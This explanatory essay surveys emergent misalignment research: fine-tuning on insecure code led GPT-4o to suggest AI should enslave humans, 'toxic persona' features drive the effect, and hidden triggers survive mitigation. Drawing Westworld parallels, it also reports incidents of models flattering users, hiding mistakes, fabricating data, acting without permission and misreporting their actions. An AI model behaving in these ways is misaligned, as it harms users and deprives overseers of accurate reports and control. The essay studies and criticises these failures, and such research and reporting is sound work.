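In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more worrying kind of spread in an experiment later published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 made-up coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that hackers could exploit.

Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026) reports that the model fine-tuned to write insecure code did so more than 80% of the time, while the original rarely did. But the fine-tuned model also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. It sometimes gave bad or violent advice in response to other questions.

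Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The 20% applies to a specific set of questions, so it doesn't mean that one in five ordinary conversations would go this way.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the control conditions, which help explain the result. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so further training on code isn't enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code didn't produce it either when the examples presented the code as educational. This suggests that the flaws matter less than what they imply about whoever is writing the code. A teacher who shows students a security hole is being helpful, unlike a programmer who adds one to a customer's software without telling the customer.

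### A character already in the model

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a general character the model had already learned. To predict text, a model has to learn how different kinds of people write, including unpleasant ones. Training it on sneaky code makes it more likely to write like an unpleasant character, and so to show that character's other traits too.

Researchers at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that feature 10 steered the original model towards misalignment best. In the original training data, this feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks,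 prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, especially those that try to change which character the assistant is playing. The researchers named it the "toxic persona", using "persona" to mean a simulated character with consistent traits.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues later found something similar in four other open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compared the models before and after the harmful fine-tuning. The fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant.

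They then changed individual features. Turning one up made an ordinary model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in a misaligned model brought it nearly back to normal. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the behaviour. To find out where the features came from, they searched a million web documents from an open collection of training data. The closest matches included many stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

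Peter Abernathy's return to his old role as the Professor somewhat resembles this, although Peter had played that role for years, while a language model has only been trained on text about villains.

### How reliable is the effect?

The persona account explains why a small change can have broad effects, since a model that can already write hostile characters doesn't have to learn hostility from 6,000 examples. But the effect is less dependable than Betley's result might suggest.

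*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the persona account but reports several limits found in other studies. Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce the effect in 12 open-weight models and found it consistently in only two, mostly among the largest. This means narrow fine-tuning often does no such damage, though it doesn't contradict the result for GPT-4o.

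Small details of the training examples can also change the outcome. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. The researchers later found that much of this effect came from a difference in response length. When they evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, the models could again cycle repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. They also found only limited evidence that the change left a stable sign inside the model, which doesn't fit well with the persona account.

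*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also cites work by Dubiński and colleagues, who tested three methods that developers use to reduce the effect. All three lowered the rate of bad answers, but certain triggers still produced them, and some of those triggers were harmless prompts. A tester who didn't use one of the triggers could mistakenly judge such a model safe.

Measurement also adds uncertainty. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), most studies report a single misalignment rate, which depends on the questions, the judge and how bad an answer has to be to count as misaligned. Two models with similar rates can behave quite differently, and a model with a low rate can still have changed a lot in one kind of behaviour.

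### Capability or behaviour?

Most of these were changes in how often a model did something it could already do. GPT-4o could flatter people before April 2025, and it could presumably write insecure code before Betley's team trained it to. The goblins are an even clearer example, since the model could always use the word.

Claude Code's problems were mainly losses of capability, although Anthropic hadn't changed the model. Claude did worse work when it had less time to think or couldn't see its earlier reasoning. The word limit was an instruction about style, but it also lowered a coding score, which shows how easily a change in style can affect capability.

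*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that a loss of capability can look like a change in behaviour on common measures used in experiments. For example, a model might recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine because fine-tuning has made it hostile or worse at medicine. Someone who only counts harmful answers would record both cases the same way.

None of these incidents gave a model an ability that surprised its makers. The closest recent case came during Anthropic's investigation of its memory bug. Staff reran the company's automatic code reviewer on the faulty changes, this time with the other code it needed to understand them. Opus 4.7 found the bug, which all the earlier reviews had missed.

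Supplying extra files takes very little work compared with training a model, so Opus 4.7 seems to have already had this ability and needed the right conditions to show it. But Anthropic doesn't report how Opus 4.7 did without the files, and Opus 4.6 failed even with them, so the newer model clearly mattered. Zhang's compression experiment is a clearer example, because rounding the weights of the same model brought back text that earlier tests had suggested was gone.

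In both cases, the earlier tests showed only what the system did under one set of conditions. If a company later gives the same model more files, more time to think or a memory, the old result may no longer apply.

### The companies and the park

The table compares the main incidents with the release of the reveries.

| Change | Review before release | Limited release first | How long it lasted | What the public or staff learned |
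|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveries | None | Yes, about 10% of hosts | A day until the recall; the rollback came later | Theresa didn't hear about Ford's addition |
| GPT-4o | Several kinds of test | A small A/B test | 4 to 5 days | Little at launch, a detailed account afterwards |
| Grok, May 2025 | Somebody bypassed it | Unknown | Unknown | A short statement with no name or wording |
| Grok, July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | 16 hours | An apology and the instructions at fault |
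| Claude Code's memory bug | Several reviews and tests | Unknown | 15 days | A detailed account |

The park's failure is easier to explain than OpenAI's or Anthropic's because nobody at the park reviewed the reveries. OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed their updates and still released the faults. OpenAI's tests didn't measure what went wrong, and Anthropic's didn't cover sessions that had been idle for an hour. The May 2025 Grok incident most closely matches Ford's conduct, since one person apparently changed the product without review.

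OpenAI restored the old version first and investigated the cause afterwards, much as Theresa wanted to do with the hosts. Rolling back is easier with a language model than with a host, because the model's weights don't change while people use it. The updates' remaining effects were outside the models, in people's chats and decisions or, in Grok's case, on the web.

OpenAI's limited release helped less than it should have because the small group of users liked the fault, whereas three hosts in the park visibly broke down. A longer A/B test that relied on the same ratings might only have made the company more confident in the update.

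OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the GPT-4o update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes had left out too much. It promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. In September 2026 it went further and published six reports of models concealing mistakes, making up data or acting without permission during training and testing (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. Bernard could have reported the reveries through such a process, but he probably wouldn't have, since he kept quiet about them to protect Ford.

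Most of what is known about these incidents comes from the companies responsible. The accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic are more believable because they include awkward details, such as the ignored testers and the failed reviews. xAI's statement about May 2025 contains much less that can be checked.

### Which updates get new safety tests?

According to OpenAI's May 2025 account, the company tested every candidate model's general abilities, checked its safety and had staff try it out. It required tests for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, only for "potentially frontier models". It also used red teaming, in which people try to break a model's safeguards, if the model was at the frontier or came with a risky new kind of product. A personality change like the one in April 2025 would therefore get the ordinary checks but not necessarily the severe-risk tests.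 The account doesn't define how large an update has to be to count as potentially frontier.

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said that problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

OpenAI applied something like this rule in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays the details from the *Wall Street Journal*. The model was less lazy than its predecessor, but it wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. It would also go ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*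 quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and stopping it from giving up too easily. As with GPT-4o, improving one tendency had apparently made another worse, but this time OpenAI was measuring the one that got worse.

The company also updates its safety reports between major models. According to the change log of its report on GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026), it added an appendix in September on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another a week later on "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra itself. So a new product can get its own entry even if it runs on an old model. OpenAI also corrected some of Astra's published scores on health questions because it had set up the original test wrongly.

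Anthropic's new rules for Claude Code cover much smaller changes. Since April 2026, its policy has been to run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt, separately for each model. A change that might make the model less intelligent also gets a waiting period, more tests and a gradual release. These rules are mainly about the quality of the model's work, and the tests wouldn't necessarily detect a model that had become deceptive.

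Outside checks may follow. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.
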